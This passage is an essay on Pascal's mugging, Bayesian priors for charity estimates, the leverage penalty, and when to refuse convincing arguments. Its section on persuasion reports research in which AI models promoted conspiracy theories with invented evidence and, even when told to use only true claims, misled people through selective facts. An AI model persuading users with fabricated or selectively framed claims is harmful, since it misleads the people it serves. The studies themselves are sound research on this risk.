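BeerAdvocate could look up the average score of all the beers on its site, but it had no particular reason to add ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. A donor considering a charity that treats parasitic worms doesn't know the average value of such charities, of health charities or of charities in general, or which average to use.

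The assumed spread in cost among charities can matter a great deal. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, took an estimate that one kind of treatment saves a life for $100 and assumed that this put it in the top 5 percent. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10.

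Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that the correction requires records of what people expected from past projects and what those projects achieved. Nobody has such records for most charitable projects, especially new kinds. Karnofsky had suggested relying on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than he could write down. The analyst agrees that intuitions are worth taking seriously, but thinks that calling their use a Bayesian adjustment makes ordinary critical thinking sound like a mathematical method.

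Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, did not think people should use it for precise calculations either. He said the point was to show that unadjusted estimates are misleading.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any exact adjustment, but it doesn't justify leaving estimates alone, because we can know that an estimate is probably too high without knowing by how much. Taking a rough estimate literally assumes a prior too. That prior would have to be so spread out that saving a billion lives per dollar is no less likely than saving one life per thousand dollars, which is implausible.

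In practice, charity evaluators make cruder corrections. GiveWell multiplies the income gains found in a deworming study by 0.13, because almost all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns that also making a full correction for the optimizer's curse would count some of the same doubt twice. Kaas makes a similar point about estimates that people have already lowered because they seemed too good to be true.

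### Quantities and yes-or-no claims

The adjustment reduces estimates of quantities, such as the number of lives a donation would save. The claim that this century will settle humanity's future is either true or false, so it contains no quantity to reduce.

Quantities and probabilities are easy to confuse because the value of a donation often depends on the probability of a disaster. Suppose a charity says there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and that a $1 million donation would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 8 billion ÷ 10,000, or 80,000 lives. A donor who doubts that the money would achieve nearly so much might reasonably reduce this estimate to 800 lives and still think the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent.

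Karnofsky made the same distinction in his reply to Kaas. His prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and he said that nothing he had written implied an extremely low probability for any particular event. A comparison that greatly favours preventing extinction could also be wrong because it undervalues ordinary charity, whose recipients may go on to help others.

The optimizer's curse can also inflate a probability if someone collects many forecasts of disaster and repeats only the most alarming. But the selection causes this inflation, and it would inflate forecasts of rain just as much.

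Shulman gave an example of why we shouldn't use a prior about charities to draw conclusions about the world. Astronomers have spent roughly $100 million finding large asteroids and ruling out an imminent collision that could cause human extinction. Kaas estimates that this saved about one life for every $10,000, counting only people alive today. If humanity has a long future, the programme was worth vastly more. But on a bell-curve prior, almost no charitable project can be worth that much, so we would have to conclude that humanity almost certainly has no long future, even though a bell curve fitted to ordinary charities can't be evidence of that.

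## Pascal's mugging and probabilities that fall as stakes rise

Karnofsky's adjustment can't limit the weight of huge claims if their probability falls too slowly as the payoff rises, and this seems to happen in Pascal's mugging.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to return the next day with ten times the money, or 100 livres. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will do so, and the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to produce the larger sum.

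The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so Pascal hands it over.

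Pascal lowered his probability when the mugger offered more money, but he settled on a probability for the magic before he heard how many days of life were on offer. He could have said that a larger promise was less likely to be kept. To be safe from every such offer, though, his probability would have to keep falling at least as fast as the promises grow, and it is hard to justify a probability that does.

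### Payoffs that outgrow their improbability

Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. Yudkowsky expected most people to dismiss the threat, but he worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would take it seriously.

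A standard way to set priors is to penalise complexity. This method represents each hypothesis as the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves the prior for every bit in the program. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a longer essay on the problem, Yudkowsky gives the example of a 20-bit hypothesis, with a prior of about 1 in a million.

This penalty can offset fairly large promises. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. A full description of his home universe, his powers and his reasons for making the offer could easily take more than 332 bits. Since 2^332 is about 10^100, the expected value of paying him would then be less than one life.

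The mugger can defeat the penalty by offering to save a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) of lives. To match that number, the description would have to be more than a googol (10^100) bits long, which is about 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a googolplex takes only a few words to define, so the new promise is hardly more complex than the old one. Much larger numbers can be defined just as briefly. For example, 3↑↑3 means 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers high.

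This causes a deeper problem than losing five dollars. An action's expected value has to include the outcomes in every possible far-fetched story about it. Suppose the stories have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the action saves 3, 9, 27 and so on lives in them. They contribute 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 lives, each more than the last, so the sum grows without limit. If every action has a sum like this, we can't use expected value to decide which action is better. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's version doesn't raise this problem because its numbers are too small. He would readily give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers, which is low enough to justify refusing an offer of 10^18 happy days.

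Several commenters on the 2007 post thought the possibilities would cancel out, since the mugger might just as well kill people because you paid. This is a fair answer to Pascal's original wager, because for any god who rewards belief we can imagine another who punishes it. But the mugger has told you what he will do, and people keep their word at least slightly more often than they do the opposite. With a googolplex lives at stake, a difference of one in a googol between the two probabilities would outweigh everything else in the world.

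### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a solution in a comment on the post. If vast numbers of people exist, very few of them can control what happens to all the rest, so a random person who claims such control is probably wrong. Yudkowsky later used the term "leverage penalty" for the rule that the prior probability of a claim falls in proportion to the number of people one could affect if it were true.

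A counting argument supports the rule. *Pascal's Muggle* assumes that at most ten decisive events settle each person's fate and that at most ten people are responsible for each event. A population of M people then contains at most 100M cases of one person being responsible for another's fate. Anyone responsible for the fates of N people accounts for N of these cases, so there can be at most 100M/N such people. The chance that a random person is one of them is at most 100/N.

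The leverage penalty applies only to claims that particular people can decide the outcome. It doesn't make an event less probable just because the event is enormous. When a commenter suggested that larger threats deserve smaller probabilities, Yudkowsky answered that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't dismiss the danger just because it would kill so many people.

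The penalty also takes away the mugger's reason for naming a larger number. Suppose his story takes K bits to describe and promises to save N lives, and he offers evidence with a Bayes factor of B. When the probability is tiny, and leaving out the factor of 100:

expected value of paying = N × 2^(−K) × (1/N) × B = 2^(−K) × B

The number of lives cancels out, so only the complexity of the story and the strength of the evidence matter. The complexity penalty is still necessary because, with the leverage penalty alone, a promise to save N lives for five dollars would have an expected value of about one life, well worth five dollars. A mugger could also name infinitely many numbers, so the total expected value across them would again grow without limit. With both penalties, the total before any evidence is at most one life, because the complexity priors of all the hypotheses can't add up to more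 than 1.

### How much evidence would be enough?

Yudkowsky applies the leverage penalty to humanity. He supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies our descendants could reach would support 10^80 centuries of life, and that all of this depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived so far. He puts the prior for being one of those people at about 10^-68.

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2^226 is about 10^68, so 226 bits would raise odds of 1 in 10^68 to about even. Your eyes send your brain roughly a million bits per second. Yudkowsky thinks looking around the room gives you enough evidence, since practically nobody but an early human on Earth would see what you see.

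Nobody could get enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky very generously puts the limit on the evidence a person could receive in a century at a Bayes factor of 10^(10^26). This would raise the probability from 1 in 10^(10^100) to 1 in 10^(10^100 − 10^26), which is practically no change. The evidence is limited because you might be hallucinating. If a googolplex people exist, even a delusion that affects only one person in 10^(10^26) will affect vastly more people than the one for whom the belief is true.

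However, the 226 bits resolve only one of the doubts about humanity's influence. What you see around you is far more probable if you are an early human than if you live in a distant galaxy billions of years from now, but it is no more probable if your species has 10^80 centuries of life ahead than if it will soon die out. If being early in a vast future starts out 10^68 times less probable than having a short future, what you see does not reduce that difference.

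This is the doomsday argument again. MacAskill used the self-indication assumption to avoid that argument, but the assumption can also help the mugger. One commenter imagined a mugger who says that everyone else in his story will know they are powerless, so you can't be one of them. Under the self-indication assumption, the huge number of people in this story makes it more probable, which offsets the leverage penalty. Yudkowsky admitted he was worried about what his proposal might imply for such problems.

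### The Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" is someone who can't believe a claim of vast influence, whatever evidence she sees. She refuses to pay the mugger because she assigns a prior probability of one in a googolplex to his claim that he will save a googolplex lives. He then tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard, and people nearby start screaming. She accepts that he has strange powers, but still can't give his claim any serious probability.

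A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute brings her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle works out that, if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Anyone who helped wipe out humanity today would prevent all those lives. People now would therefore have vast influence, so she concludes that the equations must be wrong. This result is damaging because physicists ought to judge equations by how well they predict observations, without having to check how many people they would allow to live.

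One possible reply is that the penalty at least leads to sensible behaviour. If the hole in the sky has a Bayes factor of a billion, it multiplies the expected value of paying by a billion, so the Muggle should pay even though she remains almost certain the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "overly clever", and it doesn't help the physicist, who wants to know whether the equations are true.

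Yudkowsky preferred to say that the Muggle should reconsider her prior. Someone with good priors should almost never meet strong evidence for a claim she gave a 1 in 10^100 chance. If she does, probably either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was wrong, and she should check both. He conceded that this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but he thought that anyone with limited computing power sometimes has to break them. The mugger can't exploit this by asking her to imagine the sky opening, because only the sky actually opening would give her a reason to reconsider.

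A sensible person would react this way, but the reaction suggests that the penalty is fragile. If the prior might be wrong, we should allow for that before anything strange happens, as Ord and colleagues did with safety calculations. Suppose you give a one-in-a-trillion chance to the view that priors should depend only on complexity. A trillionth of an unlimited expected value is still unlimited, so the original problem returns.

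Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge by saying that our fallibility can't raise the probability of every wild claim, or the probabilities would add up to more than 1. That is a good reply to doubt about one arbitrary claim, like Thorstad's endless carols, but it is less convincing when the doubt is about a general rule for setting priors, which has only a few serious rivals. Yudkowsky eventually called the problem "wide-open".

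### Bystanders, pigs and simulations

The penalty applies equally to other people in the street who overhear the mugger. It is improbable that this particular passer-by holds such a rare position, and equally improbable whoever is considering it. Similarly, if one person in a million has won a lottery, a ticket holder and her neighbour should be equally doubtful that she won until they see the numbers. The penalty therefore avoids the absurd result that onlookers, who could save no one, are free to believe the mugger while the only person who could act on the belief has to reject it.

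A mugger could also avoid a penalty that counts only people. In one commenter's version, he threatens to create a factory farm with an even larger number of pigs, and Bostrom's mugger offers all the extra days of life to Pascal himself. The penalty can cover these cases if we count the same things when we set the prior as when we add up the value. Someone who cares about the pigs would have to ask how likely she was to be the one person in control rather than one of the pigs. Pascal would have to ask how likely it is that today, of all his 10^18 days, is the one that decides the rest. This works, but it oddly makes the probability of a threat depend on whether one cares about pigs.

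Yudkowsky argues that the penalty doesn't require anyone to believe we live in a simulation of an early period, which is what Shlegeris suspects. It requires only that experiences like yours be as rare as the influence you claim. Whether our descendants will run such simulations is a separate question. In his example, the experience of looking round your room happens in 10^20 simulations for every time it happens in the original world. Even then, dividing an influence over 10^80 centuries of life by 10^20 leaves an influence over 10^60 centuries.

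### Are the probabilities chosen to suit the decision?

People normally form beliefs first and then use them to decide what to do. Someone who picks a low probability because a higher one would oblige her to pay the mugger has done this backwards.

Yudkowsky himself raised this worry in 2007 about a different proposal, to penalise hypotheses that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. He wrote that the penalty would solve the problem, "but is it true?" By the same rule, we might conclude that the galaxies are only lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take less computing power to simulate.

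The leverage penalty has a better defence, because the counting argument is about how many people can occupy a given position and doesn't depend on the five dollars. But Yudkowsky also defended the penalty by arguing that expected values wouldn't converge without it. Similarly, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the claim, to limit what a mugger can take. These are reasons to want a lower probability, but not evidence that the mugger is lying. Someone persuaded only by these reasons could keep her beliefs and change how she makes decisions, for example by ignoring very small probabilities or limiting how much any outcome can count.

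A defender of the leverage penalty could answer that we prefer simple theories for a similar reason, because without that preference we couldn't learn anything from experience. But someone who rejects the penalty can still learn from experience as well as anyone, and only has trouble calculating expected values.

### High stakes with ordinary probabilities

All of this concerns probabilities so small that everyone would ignore them if the payoff were modest. But people often use "Pascal's wager" or "Pascal's mugging" more loosely, for any argument with enormous stakes.

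Yudkowsky objected to this habit in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). One of his examples was cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Its supporters point out that success could bring a thousand more years of life, and critics reply that this is just Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thought the critics were reasoning that because the payoff is large, the argument would work even if the probability were tiny. From this they concluded that the probability is tiny and the argument isn't worth thinking about. But the fact that an argument would work with a tiny probability doesn't show that the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager fails because its probability is tiny and because equally probable gods would punish the same behaviour.

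A supporter of cryonics might not think the probability is tiny. A commenter on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* multiplied estimates of 95, 80, 30 and 20 percent for four steps and got about a 5 percent chance of success. This could easily be far too high, but a critic who thinks so has to say which step is less likely than the commenter supposed, and the thousand years of life have no bearing on that.

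By 2013 the looser use had become so common that Yudkowsky regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging". He complained that people used it whenever a high-stakes appeal for charity made them feel mugged, whether or not the probability was supposed to be low. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also calls this use incorrect.

### Which real claims are Pascalian?

People routinely guard against very small risks without regarding this as a case of Pascal's mugging. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, but pilots still train for it. Astronomers watch for large asteroids, although the risk of a catastrophic strike is at most about one in a million per century. The essay suggests not calling a probability Pascalian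 if it is at least one in a million. By this standard, someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe and works to prevent it isn't falling for Pascal's wager.

The essay acknowledges that a fixed cutoff has a weakness, because people can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below it. It estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and crossing one road a day for 60 years would give her about a 16 percent chance of being hurt.

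The probability we compare with the cutoff should be the probability that a person will make a difference, which can be tiny even when a disaster is likely. Suppose a stranger says that he will use magic to prevent every war this century if you give him five dollars. A war this century is almost certain, but the offer is still Pascalian because your five dollars are extremely unlikely to prevent one.

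That probability can be very small for a donor even when the disaster is fairly likely. Carlsmith originally estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI. If $10 billion of research would reduce that to 4 percent, a donor who gives $1,000, a ten-millionth of the money, lowers the risk by about one in a billion. This is far below one in a million, but ten million such donors would together lower the risk by a percentage point, whereas ten million people who each paid a mugger five dollars would almost certainly achieve nothing. The donor is funding a small part of an effort that might well work, provided the research would reduce the risk. Critics can reasonably doubt that it would, or suspect that some of it would make matters worse.

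Voting is similar. In an election with 100 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is at most about one in 10 million, but the result affects everyone in the country. A commenter on the same essay argued that even much smaller probabilities aren't Pascalian if they come from well-understood models, as they do for elections and asteroids. On this view, a probability is Pascalian if it is both tiny and more or less made up, and so could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This seems a better test than a cutoff alone. It also explains why the mugger's victim is in such difficulty, since she has no experience that would help her choose between one in a quadrillion and one in a googol.

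Some real arguments about the future fail this test. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about how long humanity might last, and on the tiny chance that any everyday act could affect its future, rather than on magic. If 10^40 lives were at stake and buying the pint had a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving them, its expected value would be 10 billion lives.

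The leverage penalty helps little here, since the drinker has no more influence than anyone else alive today. But nobody has a model that produces the figure of 1 in 10^30, or any good reason to think that the pint is more likely to save humanity than to doom it. Yudkowsky also thought that if people today can affect a future that large, they should expect to find ways to do it with a reasonable chance of success. A drinker who accepted the stranger's arithmetic would therefore do better to save her money for one of those ways.

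## When it is reasonable to refuse a convincing argument

Someone in the pub might refuse to buy the stranger a pint even though they can't say what is wrong with his argument. Alexander (2019) defends people who do this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. A friend had complained to him that few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they have heard a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided it would be a terrible skill for most people to have.

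### Velikovsky and his rivals

When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so devastating that he felt foolish for having believed the book. Replies to the rebuttals then won him back, and he changed his mind several more times.

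Reading other writers of the same kind finally helped Alexander. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years becoming an expert, so he chose to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now offers him a new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

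He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. It means refusing to accept convincing arguments in fields where you can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Alexander defends his refusal with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then the fact that an argument convinces him tells him nothing. The Bayes factor of a convincing argument is:

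P(you find the case for a claim convincing if the claim is true) ÷ P(you find it convincing if the claim is false)

If true and false claims in a field both have an 80 percent chance of getting a defence that convinces you, the Bayes factor is 1, and a claim that started at 1 percent stays at 1 percent. If the rates are 80 percent for true claims and 40 percent for false ones, the factor is 2. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so the probability rises to about 2 percent. For a specialist who is convinced by 80 percent of true claims but only 5 percent of false ones, the same argument has a factor of 16 and raises the probability from 1 percent to about 14 percent. Whether it is reasonable to refuse a convincing argument therefore depends on the reader as well as the field.

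This condition also applies to bad arguments. If true and false claims are equally likely to get a convincing defence, they are also equally likely to get a feeble one, so a feeble defence is no reason to doubt a claim. Someone who ignores good arguments for an enormous conclusion because "you can prove anything with arguments" can't consistently count bad arguments against it.

Alexander's reading doesn't quite show that false theories convinced him as often as true ones. If he picked four rival theories at random and all four seemed proven, then every false theory he read had fooled him, and his conviction was almost no evidence that a theory was true. But if he had looked at 300 theories and only four seemed proven, false theories would have fooled him only about 1 percent of the time. Assuming a true theory would certainly have convinced him, each of the four would have a Bayes factor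 of about 100. Their average chance of being true still couldn't exceed 25 percent, since at most one of the four rivals can be true. Alexander presents Velikovsky as one of the best writers in the genre, so he may have been generalising from the few theories that fool people most easily.

He also overstates what follows from a Bayes factor of 1 when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the new theory is right. A factor of 1 just leaves the prior unchanged. This matters much more for an enormous conclusion than for a merely strange one. Most people can treat a 1 percent chance that historians have misdated a dynasty as zero. But someone who accepts Davidson's prior of 20 percent for artificial general intelligence by 2100, and then refuses to listen to any argument about AI, should stay at 20 percent.

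The condition doesn't depend on the size of a conclusion either. The claim that the Earth will become uninhabitable is far more momentous than anything in Velikovsky, but it rests on a theory that astronomers can test against millions of stars. A bad argument is much less likely to survive in astronomy than in speculation about the distant future of civilisation.

Accepting a false argument is more dangerous when its conclusion is enormous, because such a conclusion can seem to justify drastic acts. Alexander recalls a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and says many were engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer may never have had a bad experience with an argument above his skill level, and so may act on a good argument for terrorism that someone else would ignore. He offers no evidence for this explanation, but the danger is real, and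 it is a reason to be cautious about acting on an argument as well as believing it.

### Do true claims convince people more than false ones?

Researchers can now compare how persuasively truth and falsehood can be argued by having the same AI model argue both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so the model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

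| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

When the models were allowed to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84).

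Some participants had an experience much like Alexander's with Velikovsky. One was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the model argued for the theory, using invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99 percent. The researchers then had the false claims corrected in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10 percent. After the corrections in the first experiment, people were on average about 6 points less confident in the theory than at the start.

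The average changes suggest a Bayes factor close to 1, but very large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. If we call an argument convincing only when it moves someone that far, its Bayes factor is 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3, which would raise a claim's probability from 1 percent to a little over 2 percent. Even 2.3 may be too high, because participants started at about 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

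Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. This was partly because it did not argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to, often turning against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64 percent as effective as the standard model, because it could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A reader who checked each fact separately would have missed the problem. In the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow instructions to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

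Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, help to explain why false arguments work so well. They had 19 AI models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values shifted opinion less than the simple instruction did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

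But the models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

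The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true. The study can't show whether they moved towards the right answer, because it measured political opinions. But both sides of almost any dispute can produce plenty of apparent evidence.

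Neither study tested arguments about humanity's long-run future. A person who reads a long essay has more time to look for rebuttals than someone in a nine-minute conversation, so she may be harder to fool. But nobody can look up what people will value in a million years the way she could look up whether aircraft leave trails of condensed water. The experiments still give her a reason to ask what happens to an author who gets things wrong. An argument is better evidence if it comes from a field where people check one another's claims and face penalties for misleading others.

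### When you are surer that the conclusion is false

Alexander refuses arguments he can't judge. The philosopher G. E. Moore refused some arguments because he was surer that their conclusions were false than that their premises were true. When sceptics argued that he couldn't know he had a hand, he replied that he was more certain that he had one than of any premise they might use.

It can be logical to reject an argument because its conclusion seems false, even if you can't tell which premise is wrong. If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be true when all its premises are, so a false conclusion means that at least one premise is false. Suppose that three premises each seem 90 percent likely, but you are 99 percent sure that the conclusion they imply is false. These credences are inconsistent, because the probabilities that the three premises are false must add up to at least 99 percent.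 At least one premise can then be no more than 67 percent likely, so rejecting the argument means doubting some premise much more than you did before.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, quotes a 2005 paper by Thomas Kelly on what to do when you can't find a flaw in an argument. Either the argument has no flaw or you aren't able to see it. Kelly thinks you should remain unmoved if your own limitations are the better explanation for not finding one. He regards this as a modest kind of dogmatism, since it comes from doubting your own ability. It is also limited, because sometimes the better explanation is that the argument is sound.

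Moore's reply is hard to use against the claim that this century will decide humanity's future, because nobody can see that the claim is false in the way Moore could see his hand. A sceptic's confidence has to come from something else, such as MacAskill's self-sampling prior, which rests on another argument with disputed premises. The sceptic may be right to trust that argument more, but then she is weighing one argument against another. The feeling that life will carry on as normal is a prediction, so it is not much like seeing a hand either.

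The reply works better against Pascal's mugger. Almost everyone is confident that Pascal shouldn't hand over his wallet, and this judgement conflicts with the general rule that we should always maximise expected value. Kelly holds that when a general principle conflicts with our judgement about a particular case, we should keep the judgement. On this view, we can give up the rule without deciding exactly how improbable the mugger's story is.

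Other philosophers think Kelly gives common sense too much protection. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes both his preference for particular cases and Moore's idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. Pickavance argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (2011) that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails.

### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

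Fantl goes further than Moore. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't say where it goes wrong. He thinks you can sometimes keep your full confidence that the conclusion of such an argument is false, even on a controversial subject, and still know that it is false.

Refusing a convincing argument is clearly reasonable in some cases. A trick proof that 1 equals 0 may hide a division by zero that you can't find, but you still know that 1 doesn't equal 0. Fantl also imagines a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. She can't explain them, and they might well convince a jury of her innocence, but she remembers committing the murder and knows that she is guilty. He extends the idea to people who know that the Holocaust happened or that vaccines don't cause autism, and who come across a clever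 argument against what they know that they can't answer.

His reasoning is close to Alexander's. An argument that looks flawless is weak evidence if a misleading argument would often have looked flawless to you as well. Suppose an amateur is 99 percent sure that an argument is misleading. She would find a sound argument flawless 80 percent of the time and a misleading one 50 percent of the time. If this argument looks flawless to her, the probability that it is misleading falls only to:

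(0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.984

A specialist with the same prior, who would miss the flaw in a misleading argument only 1 percent of the time, should fall to about 55 percent confidence. Fantl concludes that an amateur can sometimes keep her knowledge where an expert would lose it. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne 2024) questions whether being an amateur helps in this way, and Fantl defends the idea in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*. The advantage is at least fragile, because if the amateur learns that specialists can't find a flaw either, she can no longer attribute her own failure to a lack of training.

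One objection is that an argument gives you its premises as evidence, as well as the experience of finding it convincing. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A woman solves a logic puzzle correctly, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong. She is immune but doesn't know it, so she should become much less confident, even though the facts of the puzzle imply her answer. Fantl thinks an amateur should likewise set aside the steps of an argument that is too sophisticated for her and count only the fact that it seemed convincing.

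This is a good answer for steps she can't judge, but most arguments also contain steps she can judge. MacAskill's point that the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for thousands of years can be checked with little more than arithmetic. Someone can accept that point and still distrust what he infers from it about the importance of this century.

Fantl's defence also applies only to people who already know that the conclusion is false. Many people who doubt enormous conclusions don't claim to know this. MacAskill, for example, called his own 2019 estimate for the hinge of history hypothesis "very made-up", so he wasn't claiming to know that the hypothesis is false as we know that 1 doesn't equal 0.

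High stakes make the defence harder to use. Fantl holds that people should act on what they know. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a new technology won't cause a global catastrophe. If this counts as knowing that it won't, she could apparently ignore the danger. But a 1 percent chance of a global catastrophe deserves some attention, so either she doesn't know that the technology is safe in this respect, or she shouldn't always act as if what she knows were certain. Either way, her confidence isn't enough to justify dismissing an argument that the technology is dangerous.

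### What the policy costs

If everybody refused to hear arguments against what experts believe, nobody would correct the experts' mistakes, and experts have sometimes been wrong about great changes. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people never learn to be helpless. He says they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is false.

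The policy also depends on trusting the right people. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Someone who grew up in one of them and followed the same rule as Alexander, refusing every weird-sounding argument, would go on believing in astrology.

Medicine has a partial solution to this problem. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies, and then complain that 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore the latest studies because so many studies are wrong. Doctors can reasonably wait because other researchers will repeat the promising studies and pool the results, and institutions will tell doctors what to conclude.

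No institution has settled expertise on whether our century will decide humanity's future. Someone who deferred to MacAskill in 2020 would have concluded that it probably won't, and would have had to change her mind by 2025, when he had changed his. Falling back on a prior doesn't settle the question either, because philosophers disagree widely about which prior to use. Where there is no settled expertise, someone who refuses to weigh the arguments keeps whatever opinion she happened to have first.

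That opinion can also go out of date. In an example that Fantl takes from Ballantyne's earlier work, you thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago but haven't had time to follow it since. You now search the internet and find hundreds of articles and books that you haven't read, some of which challenge your view. Your old reasons still seem right to you. Ballantyne thinks it is rarely rational to keep your belief in such a case, while Fantl is more optimistic. Ballantyne's view seems better suited to fast-moving subjects such as AI, where the arguments may have become stronger since someone rejected them in 2013.

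Critics worry that helplessness spreads from fields where it makes sense to everything that seems difficult. A person who knows little about ancient history is right to distrust her judgement there. But a researcher who distrusts her judgement in her own subject may abandon every new idea as soon as she remembers that clever people disagree with it. She could avoid this without becoming overconfident by working out what an idea implies before deciding whether to believe it.

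Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and limits his helplessness to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* he attacks the idea that people should take everything experts say on faith, recalling that as a teenager he believed Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilisation like Atlantis. A person can find out whether she needs the same exception by reading the best case for several incompatible views and noting how convinced she is by each before she reads the replies. If she believes each in turn, she has good reason to discount the next case that convinces her.

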